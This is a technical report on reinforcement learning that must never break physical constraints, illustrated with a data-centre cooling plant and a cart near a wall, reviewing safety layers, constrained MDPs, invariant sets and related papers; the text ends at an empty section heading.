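# Reinforcement learning that never violates a constraint on physical systems, and why pruning unsafe actions is harder when actions are continuous

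## Learning by trial and error on physical equipment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and observing the results. Many of its early successes were in games, but engineers have since applied it to physical equipment such as data-centre cooling plants, robots and vehicles. This equipment has to operate within limits. For example, the air in a server room must stay below a certain temperature, and the motor in a robot's elbow must not exceed a certain torque. Such a limit is called a constraint, and the measured quantity it bounds is called a safety signal.

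An agent that learns by trial and error on physical equipment makes its errors on real machines. In zero-violation learning, the agent breaks no constraint at any step, starting with its first action on the real system. This requirement is severe because it applies in full even at the start, when the agent knows least.

### The learning loop

At each discrete time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state s, and picks an action a. The system then moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a number, the reward r, that scores the step. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A policy may return a single action for each state or probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

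The usual mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that still matters. Sensor readings from a real plant seldom meet that condition exactly. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem on a Google server floor by giving their model the last five sets of readings, taken 30 seconds apart.

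The discount factor settles how much the future counts. From step t onward the agent tries to maximise the return,

r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% of its face value.

Many algorithms rest on the action-value function, Q(s, a). It is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with an accurate Q needs no foresight beyond it: in each state it takes the action with the highest value. It can also improve its estimate of Q after every single step, because the values at successive steps have to agree with each other:

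Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ],

where a′ is the action that the policy picks in s′. Nothing in either formula refers to a constraint. If overheating a room costs no reward, then an action that saves energy by overheating the room has a high Q.

The agent's estimate of Q for an action it has never tried is a guess, so it must explore by sometimes taking an action other than the one it rates best. A common method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with some small probability ε and the best-rated action otherwise. When actions are numbers, the agent can instead add random noise to the action its policy proposes. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) did this for simulated robots and vehicles, using noise that drifts slowly and so tends to push in the same direction for several steps in a row. On a heavy object, noise that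 changes direction at every step mostly cancels out, and the agent learns little from it.

### A cooling plant and a cart

The first of two examples used throughout this report is a cooling plant for a server room. A fan blows air over a coil of chilled water and on to the servers, and a valve controls the flow of water through the coil. The state includes the air temperatures in the room, the temperature of the incoming water and the power drawn by the servers. The action sets the fan speed and the valve opening, each between 0 and 100%. The reward is the negative of the energy used. The constraint is a maximum temperature for the air entering the servers, say 27 °C.

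The example is awkward because the reward favours running close to the temperature limit. A fan's power consumption grows with the cube of its speed, so slowing it from 100% to 80% cuts its power almost by half. The plant therefore uses the least power when the room is as warm as the limit allows, and an agent that learns well will end up near that limit and stay there. Lazic and colleagues aimed to operate close to the upper bounds on temperature and pressure without exceeding them.

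Real plants are larger. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a server room with 11 cooling units. Each action sets a fan speed and a valve opening for every unit, 22 numbers in total, and the state has around 80 numbers, which the system collects every two to five minutes. Learned control has also been tested in ordinary buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments at two facilities. However, the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms.

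The second example is a cart on a straight track with a wall at the end. The state is the cart's distance from the wall and its speed towards it. The action is a force, forwards or backwards, up to some maximum. The agent earns reward for bringing the cart to a target near the wall, and the constraint is that the cart must not touch the wall.

The cart is included because it has inertia. Force changes its speed, and only speed changes its position, so braking takes time to affect its distance from the wall. If the cart weighs 1 kilogram, the maximum force is 1 newton, and it is rolling at 1 metre per second, it needs half a metre to stop under full braking. The cooling plant also has delays, since the temperatures along the server racks respond slowly to changes in fan or valve settings.

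### What a random action costs

In a simulator, a random action has almost no lasting consequences. If a cart hits the wall, the program puts it back at the start, and the agent has learned something from a fraction of a second of computing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which lists safe exploration among the open problems of AI safety, similarly notes that an agent in an Atari game can at worst lose some score or take some damage. In the physical world, a bad action may destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave.

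If the same procedure runs the cooling plant, a random action will sooner or later close the valve and slow the fan while the servers are busy. The room will then warm up, which can slow the servers down or damage equipment. Even random actions that never overheat anything can do harm, because large jumps in the fan and valve commands wear out the hardware over time. ε-greedy cannot avoid any of this because it draws its random actions without regard to their consequences. More purposeful exploration may be worse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that a coherent bad plan, pursued over many steps, could do more damage than isolated random actions. For example, one random shove towards the wall is often harmless to the cart, but ten in a row may give it too much speed to brake in time.

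A system can explore in simulation instead, so that only the finished policy runs on the equipment. According to *Go-Explore* (2019), most robotics work already does this because learning on a real robot is slow and may damage it. For data centres, *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes testing candidate policies on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the facility, and filtering out unsafe behaviour before deployment. This approach depends on an accurate simulator, which Zhan and colleagues argue is very expensive to build for a server room. They also argue that some difference between simulated and real rooms always remains. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says that some exploration in the real world will probably always be necessary.

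Random exploration on a live plant is possible if someone limits it in advance. Lazic and colleagues did it for a few hours. At each step they changed every fan and valve command by a random amount, up to a fixed maximum, and then clipped the result to a range that historical data had suggested was safe. This range protected the servers, and the experimenters knew it before the agent took its first step.

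### Logs from the old controller

Equipment that has been running for years usually has historical data. The plant's old controller read the sensors, set the fan and the valve, and recorded what happened, so each log entry contains a state, an action and the next state. Whatever chose those actions is called the behaviour policy, whether it was software or a human operator whose habits nobody could write down as a formula.

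Offline reinforcement learning means learning from such records without collecting more. Levine, Kumar and colleagues survey it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reserves the term for learning exclusively from a fixed dataset, to distinguish it from methods that start with old data and then gather more. Zhan and colleagues used offline learning for their 22-number problem because they considered it nearly impossible to interact with a working data centre during training.

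A competent controller keeps the plant in a narrow band, so its log contains little data from outside that band. To measure the effect, Lazic and colleagues trained one model of the plant on three hours of random exploration within set limits and another on a week of logs from the existing controllers, which was 56 times as much data. They then let each model control cooling on the server floor for about a day. When temperature and pressure were near their targets, the model trained on logs cost about 7% more in power and water, and it also missed those targets more often. The old controllers had kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed temperature offset above the incoming water, so a model trained on their logs may learn only that offset and not the effects of the fan and the valve. One day per model is a short test, and the experimenters could not control the server load or the temperature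 of the incoming water, though the loads turned out similar. The explanation is still convincing. The problem is probably worse for learning about danger, because the log of a plant that never overheated contains no examples of overheating.

### Listed actions and continuous actions

In an Atari game, the agent chooses from a short list of joystick moves and button presses. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play many of these games at human level, can therefore use a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one Q value for each action. The agent then takes the action with the largest Q value.

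A fan speed is different because it can take any value in a range, such as 61% or 61.5%. An action that consists of one or more real numbers is called continuous, and no network can have a separate output for each possible value. To find the best action, the agent has to search the whole range for the highest value of Q at every step. Lillicrap and colleagues judged that search too slow to be practical with large networks, so they trained a second network to output the action directly. Their algorithm, DDPG, became a standard tool for continuous control.

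Rounding each number to one of a few settings turns the possible actions back into a list. This is quite reasonable for one fan and one valve, but the list grows very fast as more numbers are added. Lillicrap and colleagues give the example of an arm with seven joints, where only three settings per joint produce 3⁷ = 2,187 entries. Three settings for each of the 22 numbers in Zhan's server room would produce about 31 billion.

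An algorithm can avoid the long list of actions when the aim is reward. *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (2022) reports that very coarse settings can match the reward of the leading continuous methods on common benchmarks, provided that the algorithm splits the value of a joint action into a separate part for each dimension. Safety is a separate problem, even for plain DQN with a short list. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that DQN is not a safety algorithm and needs constraints or other protection around it.

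### The goal as Dalal and colleagues set it

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) wrote about data-centre cooling units and robots, which must never violate critical constraints. They defined their goal as "maintaining zero-constraint-violations throughout the whole learning process". This rules out an agent that overheats the room while it is learning, even if it never does so afterwards. Their method, the safety layer, makes a small correction to each action that the policy proposes.

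According to the paper, avoiding constraint violations is easier when actions are discrete, because classifiers can be trained in advance on offline data to recognise violations and then used for pruning, which removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. If a fan has three speeds and a valve has three positions, there are nine combinations. The classifier labels each of the nine in the present state, and the agent picks from those that pass. The paper describes the problem as much harder with continuous actions, because the number of candidate actions is infinite.

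Dalal and colleagues make this claim in a few sentences of their introduction. They cite nobody for it, and all their experiments use continuous actions. The claim may well be right, but the reason they give is incomplete. An agent takes one action at a time, and a classifier can label a fan speed of 61.5% as easily as it can label "medium", so the difficulty with infinitely many actions must come from something other than checking a single one. Their claim about discrete actions also assumes that a classifier can learn to recognise violations from the logs of a careful controller, which may contain none.

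## Stating what "never violated" means

Dalal and colleagues ask for zero constraint violations throughout learning, but a contract for a cooling plant would need to be more specific. It would have to name the quantity that has a limit and say whether the limit applies to every reading or to an average over many. It would also have to say whether the supplier promises certainty or allows a small chance of failure, and whether the promise holds from the agent's first action or only after training. Published "zero violation" results differ on these points, and some would allow the server room to overheat.

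### Which quantity and which limit

Some constraints apply directly to the action. If the fan must not run above 90%, one line of code can reduce every larger command to 90%, and the limit holds from the first step even if the agent has learned nothing. No command sets the air temperature directly, because it depends on the incoming water, the heat from the servers and how warm the room already was, as well as on the fan and the valve.

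Dalal and colleagues use two symbols for such a measured quantity: cᵢ(s, a) is the value that safety signal i will take after the agent chooses action a in state s, and c̄ᵢ(s′) is the value that the sensor shows in the next state s′. On a system without randomness, the two are equal. The agent needs cᵢ(s, a) to choose an action, but it can only measure c̄ᵢ(s′), after the action has taken effect.

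The limit in the formula, Cᵢ, may differ from the one the operator cares about. An engineer can give the algorithm a limit of 26 °C when the true limit is 27 °C, which leaves one degree of slack. A reading of 26.4 °C then breaks the algorithm's limit but not the operator's, so readers need to know which limit the experimenters used to interpret a count of violations. Dalal and colleagues rely on slack because a system with inertia needs time to respond to a correction. Slack also helps guard against violations between readings. If a plant records temperatures every five minutes, the air could warm past 27 °C and cool again before the next reading.

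### Averages and single readings

The standard mathematical form for reinforcement learning with limits is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds a cost function c(s, a) and a limit d to the ordinary Markov decision process. The task is to find the policy that will

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(t) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(s(t), a(t)) ] ≤ d,

where each sum runs over all time steps t, and E, the expected value, is the mean over all the runs that the policy could produce. The state-wise form replaces the single limit on a sum with a limit at each step:

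c̄ᵢ(s(t)) ≤ Cᵢ for every safety signal i and every step t, under every policy run during training.

Dalal and colleagues write the inequality as a formula and add the last condition in words.

A constraint on the average can hold even when a state-wise constraint is violated. Suppose the temperature limit is 27 °C, and nine of ten readings are 24 °C while the other is 30 °C. The mean is 24.6 °C, so the constraint on the average holds, but the state-wise constraint is violated because one reading is 3 °C above the limit.

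Papers that use the CMDP seldom average the temperature itself. They usually set the cost to 1 at each step with a violation and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts violations and d is the number the designer will tolerate. On Safety Gymnasium, a widely used benchmark of simulated robot tasks, a common limit is 25. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept such limits for things like battery charge or wear, but object to them where a single violation is a catastrophe. The discount factor weakens the constraint further. With γ = 0.99, a violation 500 steps from now adds less than 1% as much to the sum as a violation now.

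In theory, setting d to zero rules out violations, because costs are never negative and their expected sum can be zero only if the probability of a violation is zero. Wagner and colleagues use this to turn a strict requirement into a form that existing CMDP algorithms accept. However, the algorithm still has to estimate the expected cost from a limited number of runs, which may not include a rare violation.

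A state-wise constraint can also use an average. For systems with randomness, Dalal and colleagues allow c̄ᵢ(s′) to stand for the expected next reading. If the next reading has a 90% chance of being 24 °C and a 10% chance of being 30 °C, the expected reading is again 24.6 °C and the inequality holds. This does not affect their own analysis, which assumes a deterministic system. But the load in a real server room fluctuates, so the specification there has to refer to the actual reading.

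### Soft, probabilistic and hard guarantees

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) groups methods by the strength of their safety guarantees. Methods with soft constraints penalize the agent for violations during training but still let it try any action. The agent can therefore act unsafely during training, especially early on. The final policy is usually safer, but it is not proven safe. The main advantage of these methods is that they need no model of the equipment.

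A method with a probabilistic guarantee restricts the agent's actions using a probabilistic model or one fitted to data, and it will occasionally miss an unsafe action. Krasowski and colleagues recommend this approach where engineers cannot put firm bounds on measurement errors and disturbances. They include the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues in this group, which is a little generous because the layer predicts the next reading with a fitted model but does not calculate how likely that prediction is to be wrong.

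A hard guarantee rules out any violation, in training and in operation. It requires a model that covers every safety-relevant behavior the real system might show, including the effects of noise and of gaps in the engineers' knowledge. The model can be much simpler than the plant as long as it is conservative. Krasowski and colleagues say that provably safe methods are not applicable without such a model. The guarantee therefore holds only while the model's assumptions do. If the model excludes failure of the chilled-water pump and the pump fails, the proof no longer applies to the plant.

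Probabilistic guarantees are easy to misread because a small probability per step can become a large one over a year. Suppose that a controller acts every five minutes and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a violation at each step. A year has 105,120 such steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^105,120 ≈ 0.65,

or about 65%. To bring it down to 1%, the chance per step would have to be about 1 in 10 million.

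Real violations are unlikely to be independent, since a hot afternoon can push many consecutive readings over the limit. If violations at the same average rate always came in hour-long runs of twelve readings, the chance of such a run in a year would be only about 8%, but the servers might well be worse off than with isolated violations. A specification that gives a probability of violation therefore needs to state the period it covers, such as a step, a year or the whole of training, and preferably limit how long a violation may last.

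The specification must also account for violations that no controller could prevent. Krasowski and colleagues report that researchers often weaken the requirement to "legal safety", which excludes unavoidable violations caused by others. For example, a self-driving car that another driver hits while it is standing still has not violated legal safety. The equivalent for a cooling plant might be a condition on the water supply.

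The contract could then require the warmest sensor at the server inlets to show at most 27 °C at every five-minute reading, from the agent's first command onward. The chance of any exception in the first year would have to be at most 1%, provided that the chilled water arrives at 12 °C or colder. These figures are invented, but a claim that doesn't specify a value for each is difficult to test.

### Why penalties come too late

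The simplest way to teach an agent about a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the limit is broken. But if overheating a room saves energy worth 12 units of reward and the penalty is 10, an agent that maximises its return will overheat it. Krasowski and colleagues add that a hand-written reward may omit details that the agent then exploits. Even with a correct reward, a policy can fail in states unlike those it was trained on.

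A very large penalty fixes the first problem, but it still comes too late. When training starts, the agent's estimate of Q is a guess, and its guess for slowing the fan at 26.8 °C includes no penalty because the agent has never received one. Sooner or later it tries this action, and the temperature passes 27 °C. The penalty enters the calculation only after this violation, and at first it lowers the value of only the last action before the violation. The values of earlier actions fall later, as the agent updates each one from the value of the next.

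The cart shows why those earlier actions matter. At 1 metre per second it needs half a metre to stop, so once it is closer than that to the wall, a collision is certain. The penalty comes only when the cart hits the wall, half a second later. If the agent acts ten times a second, it has to link the penalty to an action five steps earlier. It can replay its record of one collision many times, so it doesn't need a new collision for each step, but it must collide at least once. Dalal and colleagues expect it to need more than one collision. They write that an agent must violate the constraints often enough for the negative effect to spread through its value estimates.

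An engineer could start the penalty earlier, say at 26 °C, to warn the agent before it reaches the true limit. But an untrained agent can still go straight through the warning zone, and in the simulations of Dalal and colleagues, agents broke the limits at every zone width tested. The one exception to the argument is an agent that has already encountered the penalties in a simulator, or in logs that contain violations, and so may have learned enough to avoid them on the real plant. That agent no longer learns from penalties alone, and its safety depends on how well the simulator or the logs match the plant.

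Algorithms designed for the CMDP have the same difficulty. Many of them use a penalty with an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which rises when the measured cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Wagner and colleagues point out that the cost can never be below a limit of zero, so the weight can never fall. The agent behaves unsafely if the weight starts too low, and may do almost nothing useful if it starts too high. Wherever the weight starts, it rises only after a violation has happened.

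Constrained policy optimization (CPO), an algorithm from 2017, instead restricts each change to the policy. At each update, it looks for the highest-reward policy among those that are close to the current one and have an expected cost within the limit. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that ignores reward and reduces the expected cost as much as it can.

CPO cannot meet the state-wise requirement from the first step. Its guarantee applies to the expected cost, which is why Dalal and colleagues consider it unsuitable when every visited state must be safe. CPO also has to run a policy to measure its cost and work out a recovery step. A policy with random initial settings will usually be over the limit, so running it on a real plant would violate the constraint.

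### Zero violations after training

Learning from penalties may also fail late in training. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent that stops encountering danger also stops receiving penalties, and so loses what it had learned about danger. In their simulations, CPO and two methods with Lagrange multipliers kept committing a few violations even with a limit of zero. The explanation is plausible for these algorithms, which learn only from their most recent runs, but it is too strong as a general rule. In Wagner and colleagues' experiments, CPO finished one task, a hopping robot with a speed limit, at an average cost of zero.

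Ma and colleagues propose an algorithm called safe set actor-critic, which gives the agent a warning signal that does not depend on a collision. They call this signal the safety index. For an obstacle at distance x, which the agent is approaching at speed v, it is

φ = σ + x_minⁿ − xⁿ + k v,

where x_min is the smallest safe distance and σ, n and k are positive numbers that the designer chooses. Take σ = 0.05, n = 1, x_min = 0.1 and k = 0.5 as an illustration. A cart half a metre from the wall has an index of −0.35 if it is standing still and +0.15 if it is approaching at 1 metre per second. An action is acceptable if it leads to a next state s′ with

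φ(s′) < max{φ(s) − η, 0},

where η is a small positive number. An index below zero has to stay there, and an index above zero has to fall. A neural network learns to predict how each action will change the index, so the agent can learn from approaching a wall too fast without hitting it.

In four simulated obstacle tasks, the trained policies reached zero violations and stayed there. The paper's title refers to these final policies. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a few violations occurred early in training and that they cannot guarantee zero at that stage. The method also assumes that an acceptable action always exists. In a separate driving simulation, the violation rate was still about 0.5% after training. Ma and colleagues attribute these violations to other cars running into the agent's car after it had stopped. Legal safety would not count such collisions as violations.

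SB-TRPO, an algorithm by Wagner and colleagues, is also meant to make the trained policy safe. They assume that training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting where violations do no harm, and they leave safe exploration out of scope. The algorithm modifies CPO so that each update must achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available nearby, 75% in the main experiments, and can use the remaining freedom to increase the reward. CPO's recovery steps require the full reduction, which can leave the agent with a safe policy that accomplishes little.

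Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method converges to zero cost when the states and actions are finite in number and a zero-cost policy exists. The practical version did not reach zero on most tasks. After 20 million training steps, the share of episodes (complete runs of a task) without any violation ranged from 66% for a simulated car driving to a goal among hazards to 100% for the hopping robot. They recommend adding other safeguards when the policy is used.

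### Zero expected violation and bounded unsafe phases

In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) give a guarantee that does cover training. Their agent pursues several rewards at once, such as speed and low energy use. If the designer supplies a policy known to satisfy the constraints by a margin, then with high probability every policy run during learning has zero violation. The result covers finite sets of states and actions.

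In this theorem, "violation" means the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds the limit. This is true even of the version that Li and colleagues call stepwise, which limits the expected cost at a single step. The difference between expected and actual cost matters from the first episode. At the start of each episode, the algorithm chooses at random between the known safe policy and a policy it is still learning, with the odds set so that the expected cost of the mixture stays within the limit. In the first episode, the policy it is still learning takes uniformly random actions.

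Suppose that the cost is 1 if the room overheats at a given step, the limit is 0.1, and the safe policy has an expected cost of 0.02. The algorithm then has about a 92% chance of using the safe policy and about an 8% chance of acting at random for the whole episode. Even if random actions always overheat the room, the expected cost is 0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × 0.02, or about 0.1. This is not a violation under the paper's definition, even though the room may be at 30 °C.

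Setting the limit to zero does not solve this, because the theorem applies only if there is a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and a cost cannot be negative. If the cost records whether the room overheats, the limit must allow some chance of overheating. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar requirement for fine-tuning language models, where every policy run to collect data must satisfy the constraints, again on expected values and with high probability.

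Li and colleagues also treat the case in which a safe policy exists but nobody knows it. The algorithm first searches for one, and may exceed the limits during this phase. With high probability, the total violation is at most a constant that does not grow with the length of training.

That constant can be very large. For a single stepwise constraint, the bound on the number of unsafe-phase episodes grows roughly as H⁴|S|²|A|/ϱ², where H is the number of steps in an episode, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ϱ is the margin by which the best policy satisfies the constraint. With ten steps, 100 states and nine actions, the numerator is 900 million, and dividing by ϱ² makes the result larger because ϱ is less than 1. This worst-case figure omits constants and logarithmic factors, and the actual phase could be far shorter. Even so, the operator of a server room would have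 to accept an unsafe phase with no useful advance limit on its length.

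## Checking whether the requirement can be met before learning starts

A better algorithm than Li and colleagues' might shorten the unsafe phase, but no algorithm can avoid violations on a plant about which nothing is known. Engineers can often calculate before learning starts whether they know enough about the plant to avoid violations.

### One reading is not enough

Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, prove a result of this kind. They use a standard model from control theory,

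ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change and u is the action. The function f describes how the state changes by itself, for example when servers heat the room, and g describes the effect of the action. The theorem concerns a designer who knows g exactly but knows nothing about f. If the controller bases each action on the present state alone, it cannot guarantee zero violations.

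The proof constructs a plant that defeats any given controller. Take a function h(x) that is positive while the system is within its limits and zero on the boundary, and start the system at a state x₀ on the boundary. The controller reads x₀ and picks an action u₀. Since f could be anything, it could satisfy

f(x₀) = −∇h(x₀) − g(x₀)u₀,

where ∇h, the gradient, points in the direction in which h rises fastest. Adding the effect of the action leaves ẋ = −∇h(x₀). Unless the gradient is zero, h falls at once and the system leaves the safe region. In the server room, a single reading of 27 °C does not reveal whether the room is warming or cooling, and even full fan speed fails if the servers give off more heat than the plant can remove.

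The theorem describes a worst case. An engineer who knows the largest heat load the servers can produce knows something about f, so the theorem does not rule out a guarantee for that plant.

Ray and colleagues also show that a very short history can be enough. Under the last action, u_last, the state was changing at the rate f(x) + g(x)u_last, which the controller can measure from recent readings. If it now switches to u,

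new rate = measured rate + g(x)(u − u_last).

The unknown f no longer appears. The designer still needs to know the directions in which the actions push the state, but upper and lower bounds on the strength of each push are enough.

Suppose the room is at its limit and warming by 0.2 °C a minute with the fan at 50%. Engineers know that each ten points of added fan speed slow the warming by between 0.05 and 0.15 °C a minute. To be sure of stopping the warming, the controller must assume the weaker effect and add at least 40 points, which takes the fan to 90%. If the room were warming by 0.3 °C a minute, the controller would need to add 60 points, but the fan has only 50 left.

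The theorem does not cover that second case. Its corrections are always finite, but they can exceed what a real fan or motor can deliver. Ray and colleagues suggest starting the corrections earlier, so that a limited action is strong enough in practice, but they do not calculate how much earlier.

Another assumption is harder to meet. The matrix g must have rank equal to the number of state variables, which means that the actions can push every state variable independently. The cart fails this condition because it has two state variables and only one force. When it reaches the wall at 1 metre per second, no finite force can change its speed in that instant. The server room of Zhan and colleagues also fails, with 22 action variables for around 80 state variables.

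The paper's vehicle examples also fail the rank condition. Ray and colleagues say their bicycle model meets their assumptions, but it has two state variables and a single steering angle, so its g can only have rank 1. Their reinforcement learning simulation has four state variables and also one steering angle. They report zero violations over 500 training episodes, but the vehicle starts with every state variable at zero, where the printed formula for h gives about −98,500, far outside the safe set. A misprint could explain this, but as printed the simulation does not support the theorem. A simpler simulation with one state variable and one input meets the rank condition. Its state started at 0.1999 with a limit of 0.2, and the algorithm kept it within the limit before the competing methods had enough data to act safely.

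The guarantee also assumes continuous time and no noise, and Ray and colleagues leave discrete time and noise to future work. Both matter when a rate is calculated from the difference between two readings. If each thermometer reading can be wrong by 0.1 °C and readings are 30 seconds apart, the calculated rate can be wrong by 0.4 °C a minute, twice the warming rate in the example. Reading the thermometer more often makes this error larger.

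### Staying inside a set

Engineers who have a rough model of the plant can use a different argument, based on a control-invariant set. This is a set of states from each of which the real fan or motor can carry out some action that keeps the system inside the set for the next step. If the system starts inside the set and the controller always takes such an action, then by induction the system never leaves the set. If every state in the set is also within the limits, the system never breaks a limit.

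Every provably safe method in Krasowski and colleagues' survey relies on this argument. Their safety check accepts an action only if every next state the model allows is within the limits and has at least one accepted action. The check may reject safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. The argument doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so an untrained agent can pick accepted actions at random without breaking a limit.

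The largest control-invariant set within the limits is called the viability kernel. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a hovering spaceship that has five possible states, the last of which is a crash. In the fourth state, the ship has not crashed, but no thruster setting can prevent a later crash. In the third, exactly one action saves it. The viability kernel therefore contains only the first three states.

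### A cart that can no longer stop

The same thing happens to the cart. Give it stronger brakes than before, so that it can slow down by b = 2 m/s². At a speed of v = 1 m/s its stopping distance is

v² / (2b) = 1 / 4 = 0.25 m.

Suppose the cart is 0.15 m from the wall and a safety check looks one step of 0.1 seconds ahead. Under full braking the cart travels 0.1 × 1 − ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.09 m, so 0.06 m remains and the action passes the check. But the cart is still moving at 0.8 m/s and needs another 0.16 m to stop. It hits the wall 0.18 seconds after the check, at 0.63 m/s. To avoid the collision, the controller had to start full braking by the time the cart was 0.25 m from the wall.

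Delays can make danger even harder to detect. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a safety signal has a limit of 1 and starts at 0.5. After one action the signal drops to 0.25, which looks like an improvement. But the action's main effect arrives one step late, and the next reading is 1.125, above the limit, whatever the controller does.

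For the cart, a formula describes the control-invariant set. The set contains every state in which the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance, v²/(2b). During a step of length Δ under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance both shrink by vΔ − ½bΔ². A cart that could stop before the wall at the start of the step can therefore still do so at the end.

A designer can also keep the one-step check and add slack. Suppose that the check accepts an action only if the cart will be at least a distance D from the wall at the next step, and that the controller brakes fully when no action passes. In the worst case the cart arrives at distance D at its top speed, v_max, and has to stop within D. The slack must therefore be at least

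D = v_max² / (2b),

or 0.25 m for a top speed of 1 m/s. A controller that makes no prediction, and brakes only after a reading falls below D, may lose a whole step first. It needs v_max Δ more, or 0.35 m in total. Any error in the distance sensor adds to this. If worn brakes might manage only 1.6 m/s², the designer has to calculate with that figure, and the braking distance alone rises to 0.31 m.

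Doubling the top speed quadruples the braking distance. Fixed slack is also larger than necessary when the cart is slow. At 0.2 m/s the cart can stop within 1 cm, but the check still keeps it 25 cm from the wall, so it can never reach a target closer to the wall than that. Barrier functions and predictive filters avoid this problem by using a margin that depends on speed.

A similar estimate works for the server room. If the air can warm by 0.2 °C a minute, readings come every five minutes, and full cooling takes another three minutes to stop the rise, the temperature can climb by up to 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 °C after the last acceptable reading, so one degree of slack would not be enough.

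### What an agent learns only by failing

Few systems have a formula as simple as the cart's. Heim and colleagues point out that algorithms for approximating viability kernels need accurate models and scale poorly for many kinds of system. The alternative is to learn the kernel's boundary from data, but an agent with no model finds that boundary partly by crossing it.

Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, ask how much of the boundary an agent needs to learn. They consider a controller that takes the permitted action closest to the one a given policy proposes. The learned constraint then only has to exclude the critical set, the unsafe actions at least as close to the proposal as the nearest safe action. Suppose the policy proposes pushing the cart towards the wall with 1 newton, and any force above 0.4 newtons is unsafe. The constraint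 must exclude forces above 0.4 and up to 1.6 newtons. It can wrongly permit 1.8 newtons, because the controller would choose 0.4, which is closer to 1.

The idea was tested on a simulated hovering craft with one state variable and one action. After 20 short episodes and 196 samples, the learned constraint excluded 43% of the safe combinations of state and action, but the resulting policy differed from the best safe policy by only 2% of the action range on average. The craft failed four times during training, the last in episode 15, so learning was not free of violations.

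The saving also depends on having a sensible initial policy. When Massiani and colleagues used a policy that picks actions at random, the critical set included every unsafe action the craft could take from states where it could still avoid failure. An untrained agent is close to this case. As the agent learns, it proposes different actions, which changes the critical set, and Massiani and colleagues leave open how much extra data this requires. Heim and colleagues also learn the boundary without a model, but they guarantee safety only after learning and recommend their method where failures are harmful but not critical, so an agent that must never fail needs some knowledge of the boundary in advance.

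### A known safe action

Data centre operators usually know one safe action, which is to run the fans and the chilled water flow very high. This is expensive but keeps the air cool. Lu and colleagues start from such an action and explore outwards.

The method assumes that the plant follows a linear model with random noise, but the model's parameters can be unknown. It estimates them from the data collected so far and calculates how wrong the estimate could be. It then considers a ball around the safe action, which is a set of nearby fan and water settings, and searches for the worst combination of a plausible model and a sequence of actions from the ball. If even this combination stays within the limits, the agent may take any actions in the ball, in any order. The new data improve the estimate, so the ball can grow.

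Lu and colleagues tested this in a simulation of one fan coil, a unit like the cooling plant in the example. The model came from a Google data centre and had five state variables, two actions and steps of 30 seconds. Its accuracy mattered a great deal, because above a relative error of 2.15% the ball contained only the known safe action.

That creates a problem at the start, because a plant that always runs at one setting produces no data on what happens when the setting changes. The algorithm avoids this by taking as input a small ball of safe actions around the known safe one. In the experiments, the ball's radius was 0.1, or about 5% of either setting. The operator therefore has to know one safe action and that small changes to it are also safe.

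Learning was slow. After 20,000 samples, or about 166 hours on one fan coil, the guaranteed bound on the model's error was 1.5% with a single ball and 1.1% with up to 14 balls around different actions. The actual errors were four to five times smaller than these bounds, so the agent was more cautious than necessary. Exploring on many fan coils at once would make learning faster.

The safety claim also has weaknesses. The experiments test only whether the expected value of the safety signal stays below the limit, and the paper doesn't report how many violations occurred. The search for the worst combination is approximate, so it may miss a dangerous one. Lu and colleagues expect the safe action to bring an overheated room back within its limits eventually, but that isn't enough if every reading must be at most 27 °C. The operator must also know how warm the room can get before maximum cooling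 can no longer keep it from exceeding 27 °C.

### A fallback controller

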